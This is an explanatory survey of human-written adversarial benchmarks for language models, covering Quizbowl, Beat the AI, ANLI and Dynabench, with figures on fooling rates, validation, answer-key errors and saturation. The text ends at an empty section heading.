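# Human-written adversarial datasets for large language models, and the gap between annotator and model

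## What it means to write questions against a model

An adversarial dataset for a language model is a collection of questions that people wrote to make a model fail. The author usually tests each draft on a model and keeps the questions it gets wrong. Researchers use these datasets to measure models, find their weak points and train better ones. The method developed between 2017 and 2019, when quiz enthusiasts and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote questions against models that were tiny by today's standards. Subject experts have since used versions of it against the strongest commercial systems. An item is one question together with the answer its author says is correct. That answer is called the answer key, and it can be wrong.

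### One question from start to finish

In Quizbowl, an academic quiz, players hear a paragraph of clues, hardest first, and interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, gave Quizbowl writers a screen that shows a model's guesses as they type. In their example, a writer chooses Johannes Brahms as the answer and begins with a clue that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer some pieces he later used. The model answers Brahms before the sentence is finished. The writer sees that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so they replace it with his job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and add that scholars disagree about who composed the theme in question. The model then guesses Frédéric Chopin. It answers Brahms again when the writer adds a sentence mentioning the "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", but gets it wrong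 once the writer puts that title into German.

A question that a model gets wrong may just be a bad question, so other people have to try answering it. Wallace and colleagues mixed sixty adversarial questions with sixty from a national high-school championship and read them to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

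Other projects use the same loop but decide who won by a fixed rule. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), a crowdworker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer in the text. The model then answers the question from the same passage. A program compares the two answers by word-overlap F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the worker's answer with the share of the worker's words that appear in the model's. If F1 is above 40%, the model counts as right and the worker tries again. For example, if the worker highlighted "New York" and the model returned "New York City", the shares are two thirds and one, F1 is 80%, and the model wins.

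This rule also makes mistakes. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) report on 100 questions they wrote on Dynabench, a web platform for this kind of writing. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues introduced the platform in *Dynabench* (2021). By Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan's count, it scored twelve answers incorrectly. In ten cases it counted a wrong answer as correct. For instance, when asked when a walkway was open to pedestrians only, the model gave the closing time as 3:30 pm instead of 6:00 pm, but the answer was accepted because enough of the other words matched. In the other two cases, the platform marked a correct answer wrong because the annotators had highlighted the wrong text.

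### Three ways to build a test

Most tests in the field are static benchmarks. People write the items, usually with no model involved, and everyone then reuses the same fixed set. This keeps scores comparable, but a set becomes less useful once the leading models score too high for it to separate them. Kiela and colleagues note that GLUE, a bundle of language tasks from 2018, reached this point, called saturation, within a year. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes the same cycle in much newer tests of reasoning.

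Adversarial filtering brings a model in after the writing. *SWAG* (2018) introduced the technique for a task in which a model must pick the likeliest continuation of a scene from four. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, rebuilt that test with stronger models. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. A language model writes a large surplus of wrong endings for each scene.
2. A program splits the data at random and trains a classifier on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
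3. In the other part, the program replaces the wrong endings that the classifier spots easily.
4. The program repeats the split and the replacement until the classifier stops getting worse.
5. Crowdworkers weed out any "wrong" endings that sound plausible.

People scored 95.6% on the filtered dataset, HellaSwag, while BERT-Large, then one of the best models, scored 47.3%. Guessing gives 25%. How well filtering works depends on the models used to do it. SWAG had been filtered against weaker models, and BERT soon reached 86% on it. When Zellers and colleagues removed the scene and scrambled the words of each ending in SWAG, BERT still picked the right ending 60.4% of the time, which suggests that it was mostly recognising the style of machine-written text.

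With live writing, the author sees the model's answers, as in the Brahms example, and can use them to find and target the model's weaknesses. That is the method's advantage over filtering, but also its main risk, since an author can end up targeting the quirks of one particular model. When a team repeats the process in rounds and retrains or replaces the model between them, this is usually called dynamic adversarial data collection. Terms vary, though, and *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) uses "adversarial filtering" for live writing as well.

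### Why authors began writing live

By 2017 models were scoring close to people on several crowdsourced tests, and researchers suspected that the scores overstated the models' ability. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They added one irrelevant sentence to the end of a paragraph and asked the same question again. One paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model that had correctly named Elway answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. The models were relying on sentences that shared words with the question, which is often enough to answer ordinary SQuAD questions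 correctly.

Crowdworkers also left clues to the right label in what they wrote. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large inference dataset, crowdworkers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of the items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Workers in a hurry had used the same devices, such as adding "not" or "nobody" to make a contradiction, or inventing a purpose to make a neutral sentence. The best of three inference models that read both sentences had an accuracy of 86.5% overall, but 72.7% on the items this classifier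 got wrong.

Deleting the easy items afterwards does not fully solve the problem. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then points to one of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested, among other things, having a model flag overused patterns during writing. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in items written by language models, so replacing the crowdworkers with machines would not have helped.

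In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) described an early attempt at human attack, a contest between "builders" of language systems and "breakers", several of them university teams with linguistic expertise. The breakers saw the systems' output on practice data, then wrote their test cases without live responses from the systems. Within two years, Wallace and colleagues had quiz writers work against a model that responded live, and Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, did the same with crowdworkers at a much larger scale.

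### What makes an adversarial item good

Kiela and colleagues define the annotator's goal as creating an example that the model will misclassify "but that another person will not".

People must be able to answer an adversarial question. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, found that question writers under pressure from strong models sometimes write vague questions. One writer asked what piece of clothing people wear underneath the shirt, but the answer varies by country. They also point out that "people can answer it" is a loose standard, because people differ in skill and so do models. Their remedy is item response theory, a statistical model that jointly estimates each answerer's skill and each question's difficulty.

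A correct answer key matters even more here than in an ordinary test, because the loop keeps questions on which the author and the model disagree, and a mistake by either can produce a disagreement. The better the model, the larger the share of kept questions that are likely to be faulty.

The model should also miss the item for a reason that matters. Ettinger and colleagues built this into their rules. Breakers wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a pair counted if the system got one right and the other wrong. The difference between the sentences had to be small enough to point to a cause of the error. A system that labels "I love this movie!" positive and "I'm mad for this movie!" negative has probably reacted to the word "mad". The German title in the Brahms question is a more doubtful case. It shows that the model relied on the English wording, but a model with some German in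 its training data would answer the question without knowing anything more about Brahms.

Bowman and Dahl make this point a general objection. They argue that collecting items that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. It can remove items that test skills the task requires but the model in the loop already has. A new model can also top the leaderboard merely by making different errors from the old one, since the test contains only the old one's errors. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) give this view some support in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They found that model rankings on filtered sets can depend heavily on which model did the filtering, and that their filter favoured items on which people disagree. Their result concerns automatic filtering, though, and people writing questions with careful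 checkers may do better.

Kiela and colleagues reply that worst-case performance matters more than average performance once a system does critical work, and that using several different models in the loop makes the data less dependent on any one of them. The positions are closer than they sound, since Kiela and colleagues would also test on good static sets, and Bowman and Dahl would accept periodic adversarial contests alongside a conventional benchmark. They still disagree about whether adversarial items can serve as the main measure of progress, and on that question the objection about different errors seems hard to answer.

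### The gap between annotator and model

Annotator-model asymmetry is the gap between what a model can do and what the people who write and check items know, can do and can see. The literature has no fixed definition of it. The closest established term is "capability asymmetry", from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assigns a capability number to a judge and to each of two AI advisers, and requires the judge's number to be lower than the stronger adviser's or, in a stricter version, lower than both. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a non-expert, a capable model and an expert who supplies the reference answer.

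Dividing the gap between annotator and model into four separate gaps is more useful than measuring it with a single number, because a person writing questions can be ahead of the model in one respect and behind in another.

The most obvious gap between annotator and model is in knowledge. Few people have memorised every aria in every opera, but a computer can do this easily, so an opening clue that is hard for Quizbowl players can be the easiest one for the machine. Where people know more, their lead may not last. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful study of people checking model answers. They concluded that the checkers' success probably came partly from knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

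Writing questions against a model also takes effort, because each failed attempt uses up the author's time, though the model can answer it with very little computation. In the study by Romero Diaz and colleagues, annotators working alone needed about 26 minutes for each question that fooled the model, and this time tends to increase as models get stronger.

Question writers also differ in how well they can tell why the model erred. The person who wrote the Brahms question could trace the model's first answer to a name on a Wikipedia page, but Romero Diaz and two colleagues had to guess. Each rated how confident they were that a question would fool the model, and their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately, although all three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing. Sung and colleagues argue that large language models have widened this gap, leaving writers with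 little idea why a question failed.

The last gap is the ability to check whether an answer is right. *UQ* (2025) gave leading models questions that nobody had yet solved. Answers to 144 of them passed an automatic screen, but human reviewers judged answers to only 91 of those questions and accepted answers to ten. Nobody could say whether the models had solved the other 53.

### Validation and human baselines

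In validation, people other than the question's writer check the answer key. This separates the claimed fooling rate, the share of attempts on which the model disagreed with the writer, from the validated rate, which counts only the cases where the checkers agreed with the writer. Projects require different amounts of agreement. Nie and colleagues asked two people to confirm the writer's label and brought in a third if those two disagreed. Bartolo and colleagues kept a test question if at least one of three non-experts gave a matching answer, and they acknowledge that even this rule discards some valid questions. Both rules depend on checkers who can answer the questions, and such people are harder to find as the questions get harder.

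Giving the job to a model has its own problems. For *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three of the researchers reviewed 127 apparent errors by models that read images and text, and by majority vote they judged 20 of the items, about 16%, to be faulty or ambiguous. When two models judged the same items, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the human majority on about 12% and Claude Opus 4.6 on about 16%. The researchers had oversampled items that a model judge had flagged as faulty, so none of these figures is an estimate for the whole dataset.

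A human baseline is the score people get on the same test. Without one, a low model score could mean either that the test is hard or that it is flawed. The baseline depends heavily on how researchers compute it. HellaSwag's 95.6% comes from a majority vote of five crowdworkers, which hides individual mistakes, while Bartolo and colleagues scored one randomly chosen person per question. Bowman and Dahl add that where people legitimately disagree, a model can learn to predict the most popular answer and so outscore any single person who gives an honest opinion.

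Selection can distort the human baseline too. In the main attack by Jia and Liang, a program tried up to five altered versions of each paragraph and kept the one that lowered the score most. People's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under that rule, largely because a careless answer to any one version counted against them. They scored 89.2% with a single random version.

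## Adversarial NLI: three rounds against stronger models

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) brought adversarial writing against a live model to the scale of ordinary crowdsourcing. Crowdworkers wrote about 169,000 examples in three rounds, with stronger models after the first round. The researchers recorded how often the writers fooled each model, how long it took them, and how often other people confirmed the model's error. The results are early evidence of how a better model affects the people writing against it.

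### The task and the procedure

Natural language inference is the task of judging how a statement relates to a text. Facebook AI's *Introducing a new, large-scale dynamic dataset to push the limits* (2020), the blog post that announced ANLI, uses the example text "Socrates is a man, and men are mortal". "Socrates is mortal" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "Socrates is immortal" is a contradiction, and "Socrates is a philosopher" is neutral, because the text neither implies nor contradicts it.

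One item in the dataset uses a news report about a biker who left the road and hit a lamppost. The worker had to write a statement that follows from the report and wrote "The Lamppost was stationary". The model labeled it neutral, while both checkers labeled it entailment. Whether the lamppost was moving isn't mentioned in the report, but people know that lampposts don't move.

Nie and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and ran each round as follows:

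1. A worker receives a text and a target label, phrased as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither.
2. The worker writes a statement that deserves this label. The model classifies it, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model picks the target label, the worker tries again with the same text and label, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If the model picks another label, the worker stops and explains why it may have failed.
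4. Two other workers label the pair, with a third as tie-breaker. When two checkers agree on a different label, theirs replaces the writer's. When nobody agrees, the researchers discard the item.
5. The researchers build the development and test sets only from errors that checkers confirmed. The training set also takes in relabeled items and statements the model got right, which nobody checked.
6. They train a new model on the enlarged data and start again.

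Workers earned a bonus only for model errors that the checkers confirmed, so they had little reason to submit nonsense. Pay also rose as the rounds became harder.

In round 1 the adversary was BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts. The workers wrote about short Wikipedia passages. For round 2 the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, and added the round 1 data and a set of fact-checking claims to its training data. They trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The workers received new Wikipedia passages. For round 3 the researchers also trained the RoBERTa copies on the round 2 data, and they added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles and passages from an older inference test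 to the Wikipedia texts.

### What the rounds cost

The table gives the figures from Nie and colleagues, plus an added column showing the share of claimed errors that the checkers did not confirm. This share is one minus the ratio of the verified rate to the claimed rate.

| Round | Claimed error rate | Verified error rate | Claimed errors not confirmed | Tries, mean / median | Seconds per verified error, mean / median |
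|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 38% | 3.4 / 2.0 | 199.2 / 125.2 |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 51% | 6.4 / 4.0 | 355.3 / 189.1 |
| 3, all texts | 17.47% | 8.60% | 51% | 6.4 / 4.0 | 284.0 / 157.0 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 53% | 7.4 / 5.0 | 337.3 / 189.6 |
| All rounds | 18.54% | 9.52% | 49% | 5.7 / 3.0 | 282.9 / 156.3 |

The verified error rate fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 2. It rose slightly in round 3, even though the model had improved again, because the new kinds of text gave workers new ways to fool it. The Wikipedia rows are the fairer comparison because they keep the type of text the same, and there the rate kept falling. In those rows, about half of the examples that seemed to fool RoBERTa failed the check.

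The table gives the number of tries up to the first model error, whether or not the checkers later confirmed it. Dividing one by the verified rate gives the number of statements per verified error, which was about 5.5 in round 1, 12 in round 2 and 14 in the Wikipedia part of round 3. The time per verified error rose sharply after round 1 and then levelled off.

The stronger model does not explain all of this. The limit on tries doubled after round 1, which let workers keep trying on texts where the model was hard to fool, and this by itself lowers the success rate per attempt. Nie and colleagues treat the error rate as a measure of model quality only if the annotators and text difficulty stay constant. In *Beat the AI*, where the task stayed the same, annotators also took longer per valid question against stronger models.

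The workers' tactics changed too. A linguist tagged 500 development items from each round. Reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages, appeared in 38% of them in round 1 and 32% in round 2. For round 3 the paper gives both 10% and 17%. Items that needed outside knowledge rose from 53% to 63%. Workers seem to have given up simple tricks as the models learned them, though changes in the texts may also have contributed. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and numbers appeared in 72% of the round 1 texts and 42% of those in round 3.

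### How far the test sets depend on their adversary

BERT-Large scored zero on the round 1 test set, since the set contains only items it got wrong. The RoBERTa models used in rounds 2 and 3 scored about 20% on their own rounds, well below the 33% expected from guessing. But a RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, with no adversarial data, correctly answered 47.6% of the round 1 items that BERT-Large got wrong.

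The results show modest signs of the bias that Bowman and Dahl warned about. When both models were trained on all the data, XLNet, which annotators never tried to fool, scored 48.3% on round 3 and RoBERTa scored 44.4%, even though RoBERTa did better on SNLI and MultiNLI.

Crowdworkers can leave clues to the answer in their wording. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the statements without the texts, and it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. With the texts, RoBERTa scored 48.9% and 44.4%, only about two points more. Nie and colleagues conclude that the items are very hard, and they rule out bad training data by showing that a model trained only on ANLI does well on MultiNLI. That seems right, but the statement-only scores are well above guessing, so the adversarial loop had not removed the clues.

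Adversarial collection may have created new spurious cues by reversing old ones. If a model associates "not" with contradiction, a worker can fool it with a negative statement that follows from the text, and "not" then starts to be associated with entailment in the resulting data. Two of the published examples fit this pattern: "It was never confirmed that Bernardo Provenzano was the leader of the Corleonesi", and a statement that a hospital had "still not integrated" its services. The writer labelled both as entailment, and the model chose a different label each time.

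### Why stronger models raise both cost and error

The share of unconfirmed successes rises as the model improves, even if the writers are just as careful. To see why, let *v* be the share of attempts with a sound answer key, *f* the model's failure rate on sound items, and *g* the rate at which it disagrees with a faulty key.

An attempt produces a sound success with probability *vf*. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one sound success is therefore 1/(*vf*). Faulty items also produce apparent successes, at a rate of (1 − *v*)*g* per attempt. Among all apparent successes, the faulty share before checking is

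(1 − *v*)*g* / ((1 − *v*)*g* + *vf*).

Suppose that 95% of attempts have sound keys and that the model disagrees with 80% of the faulty ones. These values are made up, not estimates from ANLI. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 have faulty keys, and the model disagrees with 40 of them. How many of the other 950 keys it disagrees with depends on how good the model is.

| Failure rate on sound items (*f*) | Sound successes per 1,000 attempts | Faulty successes per 1,000 attempts | Attempts per sound success | Faulty share before checking |
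|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 475 | 40 | about 2 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 40 | about 11 | 30% |
| 0.02 | 19 | 40 | about 53 | 68% |

Every row includes the same 40 faulty items, while the number of sound items that fool the model shrinks. Even a model that never failed on a sound item would appear to be fooled 4% of the time. Once the claimed fooling rate gets close to 4%, most of it comes from faulty items.

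The example probably understates the faulty share for strong models. An author who has failed many times may start to write vaguer questions, which lowers *v*. A better model is also more likely to give the right answer when the key is plainly wrong, which raises *g*. Both changes increase the faulty share.

The ANLI results move in the predicted direction but don't match the predicted numbers exactly. Between rounds 1 and 2, verified errors fell from 18.3 to 8.1 per 100 attempts, while unconfirmed errors fell only from 11.4 to 8.5. If every unconfirmed error had come from a faulty key, and writers had made mistakes at a constant rate, the unconfirmed rate should hardly have changed. It probably fell in part because checkers sometimes reject sound items, and there are fewer of these to reject when the model fails less. The 38% and 51% in the earlier table therefore include checkers' mistakes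 and real ambiguity as well as writers' mistakes, and shouldn't be read as the shares of faulty keys.

### What checkers can and cannot repair

Suppose that checkers reject 90% of the faulty successes in the example and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones. The faulty share after checking is about 1% when the model fails on 50% of the sound items, 4% when it fails on 10%, and 19% when it fails on 2%. To bring the 19% below 5%, the checkers would have to catch about 98% of the faulty items. Checkers therefore have to improve as the model does to keep the dataset equally clean. Checking also makes the items more expensive, because writers have to replace each sound item that a checker rejects.

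The checkers seem to have done well in 2019. Although they rejected between a third and a half of the claimed model errors, the linguist who tagged the development items found only 3% to 4% of those items ambiguous or debatable. Independent checkers are good at catching mistakes because they are unlikely to make the same ones as the writer. When two of them agree on a different label, they can correct the writer's label.

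The checkers help much less when they share the writer's assumption. In one round 3 story, Greg fills in a survey and gives "all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The worker wrote that he gave *some* of it and labelled this a contradiction, and both checkers agreed. The model chose entailment, which counts as an error in the dataset. In conversation, "some" often suggests "not all", but anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it, so many logicians would accept the model's answer.

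Answer keys can also go out of date. In round 2, one statement is that the film *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The original came out in 1978 and the remake in 2004, so this was true in 2019, and the two checkers rightly confirmed it. A model that uses today's date would now be right to reject the statement, but its answer would not match the key.

### Dynabench

In 2020, Facebook AI, the research arm of the company now called Meta, released Dynabench, a public website that used the method. Visitors could see which words had most influenced the model's answer. They could also record why their own answer was right and why the model might have missed it.

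The site opened with four tasks. For inference, Kiela and colleagues describe a fourth round following the three in ANLI, with a wider range of Wikipedia articles and two models with different architectures in the loop. For sentiment analysis, workers asked to edit a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than those who started from nothing. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. After four rounds of attack and retraining, the model's error rate had fallen, and the final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate diagnostic test.

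Kiela and colleagues also reported validated error rates, ranging from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech, and took them as proof that language processing was "far from solved". The inference rate covers 170,294 examples, only about a thousand more than the three ANLI rounds contain, yet the verified error rate for those rounds was 9.5%. A thousand new examples cannot explain the difference, so the two rates must be based on different ways of counting attempts.

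Kiela and colleagues reported that a validated SNLI example cost about $0.50, a MultiNLI example $0.64 and an ANLI example around $1.00. They expected the cost to rise with each round, as the formula above also implies, but thought the data could still be good value if it stayed useful for longer. They thought the main obstacle to adoption would be comparing results on a benchmark that keeps changing. They argued that translation researchers already work this way, since nobody compares scores from different years' contests.

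Much of the platform's later use was more conventional. *Dynaboard* (2021), a system for scoring models on the site, used the three ANLI rounds as fixed test sets. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a tool that let outside groups set up their own tasks. For example, researchers used the site to collect hateful posts built around emoji. Another group used only the leaderboard and scoring services and had not yet collected any data there.

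Meta later passed Dynabench to MLCommons, a consortium best known for speed tests of AI hardware. By then the site had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples. MLCommons later merged the project with DataPerf, a set of contests about data quality. The merged group's page, *Data-centric ML Research Working Group*, lists Dynabench as the platform for its benchmarks. A benchmark that depends on new rounds needs continued funding, unlike a static one, which costs almost nothing once it exists.

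### Was the task "impossible to saturate"?

In its 2020 post, Facebook AI wrote that the repeated rounds made the task "impossible to saturate". Its 2021 post *Dynaboard*, which introduced the scoring system, again promised benchmarks "that won't saturate". Nie and colleagues were more cautious. They said ANLI might saturate quickly, but that people could then collect a new round.

Each ANLI round became a fixed test set once it was finished, and scores on all three have since risen substantially. The best round 3 result in the original paper was XLNet's 48.3%. HyperAI's leaderboard of published results, *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test*, lists round 3 scores of 67.1% for Google's PaLM 2-L and 74.8% for the much smaller T5-3B. It also lists T5-3B at 81.8% on round 1 and 72.5% on round 2.

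More recent tests have used other methods, so their scores are not directly comparable. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, on the round 3 development set. None scored above 70%, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six small and mid-sized open models on round 3. The best, Gemma 3 27B, scored 60.0 with no examples in its prompt and 66.84 with 24, measured by macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels.

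None of these are leading models by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published an ANLI score for one that is. Developers have largely stopped reporting results on inference tests. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper included one, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) attributes the shortage of results to a shift towards general reasoning benchmarks. Today's best systems are far stronger than Gemma 3 27B and would very probably score higher, so the published scores are a lower bound on what models can do.

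*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80%, and found that nearly all the pre-2025 benchmarks in its survey had passed that mark. By this rule, T5-3B has saturated round 1 and is about five points short on round 3. How much higher scores could go depends on the answer keys, and there may not be much room above 80%, since individual checkers agreed with the writer's label only 83.9% of the time in round 3.

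When models score near the top of such a test, many of their remaining errors are likely to be disputes over whether the answer key is right. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI answers that counted as errors for the largest Llama model and found some room for interpretation in every one. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three GPT-5.6 models on MultiNLI items that about a hundred people had labelled. The models scored between 68% and 72% with the loosest requirement for human agreement, and between 98% and 100% on the items where people agreed most. These are not ANLI items, but adversarial writing would not protect ANLI from the same problem.

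Meta's statement is more defensible as a claim about the continuing process, because researchers can always start another round. But a new round may not produce a useful test. Writers still have to find sound items that the model fails, at a price someone will pay, and checkers have to recognise those items among a growing share of faulty ones.

Using models to write and check statements costs less than using people. In *VAULT* (2025), one language model writes the statements and three others check them. The target model, however, was a RoBERTa model with 125 million parameters, far weaker than the models that checked the statements. When the target is the strongest model available, no stronger model can check the answers.

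## Beat the AI: one task against three models of rising strength

In ANLI, the source texts and the number of tries changed along with the model, so the effect of a stronger model is hard to isolate. "Beat the AI", by Bartolo and colleagues, changed only the model and kept the task, the source of the passages and the rules the same. Crowdworkers wrote questions against each of three models, and the team kept 12,000 questions per model: 10,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing.

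### The opponents and the rules

The weakest opponent was BiDAF, an older type of neural network. Unlike the other two, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, it had no broad pretraining on general text. All three learned the task from SQuAD, where every answer is a stretch of words from the passage. On ordinary SQuAD questions, their average F1 scores were 77.5 for BiDAF, 90.3 for BERT and 93.6 for RoBERTa.

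A worker beat the model if the word-overlap F1 between their answers was 40% or less. The team chose this threshold after early trials.

Workers earned $2.00 per task for writing up to five questions that beat the model, all about one passage. They could submit fewer, particularly when the passage was short. Of the 1,386 people who completed the training exercise, 752 qualified. The researchers kept checking samples of each person's work and threw out everything by the 99 workers whose questions were not good enough. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents for each question in the final sets.

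### What changed as the opponent improved

| Opponent | Attempts that beat the model | Mean time per task | Questions judged answerable | Human F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 551.8 s | 87.95% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 722.4 s | 85.41% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 686.4 s | 82.63% | 73.7 |

The fooling rate dropped most between BiDAF and BERT. Time per task rose by 31% between those two and then fell by 5% for RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues don't explain the 5% fall. Workers may have improved with practice, or submitted fewer questions per task when the model was hard to beat. Because pay was fixed at $2.00 per task, the extra time lowered workers' hourly pay from about $13 against BiDAF to about $10 against BERT.

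A question counted as answerable if at least one of three other workers gave a matching answer. Applying those percentages to all attempts gives roughly 52 confirmed successes per 100 attempts against BiDAF, 40 against BERT and 36 against RoBERTa. There were about seven unconfirmed successes per 100 attempts against each model. The earlier arithmetic, in which a steady number of faulty items makes up a growing share of a shrinking total, fits these figures better than it fits the ANLI figures. However, some of the rejected questions were probably sound but too hard for the checkers, and there may have been more of those against the stronger models.

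The questions also became harder for people, whose F1 fell by almost five points between the BiDAF and RoBERTa sets. Exact match, the share of answers identical to the author's, rose from 62.6% on the BiDAF set to 63.9% on the BERT set, then fell to 58.7% on the RoBERTa set. But difficulty increased much more for machines. A RoBERTa model trained only on SQuAD scored 64.3 F1 on the BiDAF set and 43.5 on the BERT set, though neither set was written against RoBERTa. People's scores on the same two sets differ by less than two points.

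These fooling rates depend heavily on the rules set for workers. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a follow-up on the same task, reports an experiment that randomly assigned workers to one of four RoBERTa models with different training data. Each worker could write up to 50 questions and earned $0.20 per question, plus a $0.50 bonus for each one confirmed to have beaten the model. The model trained only on SQuAD, like the 2020 RoBERTa, failed on 20.7% of the questions, compared with 44.0% in 2020, or 36% after the correction for answerability. In 2020 workers had to keep trying until they beat the model, which probably gave them more reason to look for its weaknesses.

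The follow-up also shows why time per task is a poor measure of effort. The hardest of the four models to fool, which was trained on adversarial questions and many more machine-written ones, failed on only 8.8% of questions. Workers spent only slightly longer on each question for this model (113 seconds) than for the SQuAD-only model (97 seconds). Dividing those times by each model's overall error rate gives about 28 minutes per confirmed error for the hardest model and eight minutes for the SQuAD-only model.

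### How the questions changed

SQuAD questions tend to repeat the wording of the passage. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF set, 2.1 in the BERT set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. The answers also became longer, and fewer of them were dates, names or numbers, which models could often find just by looking for the type of answer the question called for.

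Bartolo and colleagues also labeled 100 questions from each set by the kind of reasoning required. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those in the BiDAF set. The adversarial questions needed more paraphrase, outside knowledge and steps of inference. Questions needing outside knowledge or several steps of inference became more common as the opposing model improved.

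For example, one passage gives the cast of the film *Stormy Monday* as Tommy Lee Jones, Melanie Griffith, Sting and Sean Bean, and the question is which musician appeared in it. The reader has to know that Sting is a musician. Another passage mentions that the painter Tamara de Lempicka married the lawyer Tadeusz Łempicki, and later that she represented Art Deco. The worker asked, "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" The reader has to identify the artist and then find her husband's name.

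Workers also seem to have adapted their questions to the model. Questions that compare two things, such as which of two people was elected earlier, made up 11% of the BiDAF sample but only 1% of the BERT sample and 3% of the RoBERTa sample. BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons, so workers had less reason to use them against the other two models.

Some of the changes made the questions worse. The team released the sets as AdversarialQA. On its website, a question from the BERT set calls Kenya's new constitution "a radical divergence from the previous set of guidelines for a country". The phrase avoids the passage's wording but makes the question hard for people to follow too. Another question asks for the chemical name for oxygen, when the passage contains "dioxygen", "O2" and "triplet oxygen". In the RoBERTa set, a worker asked which letter the abbreviation for acid anhydrides begins and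 ends with, which tests attention to spelling more than understanding of the passage.

### Some failures belonged to a single training run

Each model had an exact-match score of zero on the set written against it, because workers could submit only questions the model had got wrong. To find out whether those failures were typical of the model, Bartolo and colleagues trained ten new copies of each. The copies differed from the original only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples.

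On the test questions, the new BiDAF copies averaged 11.6% exact match, the BERT copies 18.9% and the RoBERTa copies 16.1%. An average copy therefore correctly answered between about a ninth and a fifth of the questions that the original had got wrong. The share that at least one of the ten copies answered correctly must be at least as large, and is larger if different copies got different questions right.

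A new model that gets 15% of an old adversarial set right may be no better than the model the set was written against. The right baseline for measuring later improvements is therefore the retrained copies' score rather than zero.

Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models as the opponent. ANLI's later rounds used several RoBERTa copies, but only one at a time, so one copy's mistake was enough to keep an item. Requiring several independently trained copies to fail would remove more of these accidental failures. It would also lower the fooling rate, so each item would cost more to collect. Faulty items would still pass easily, because sound models' answers tend to differ from a wrong answer key.

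### How the sets aged

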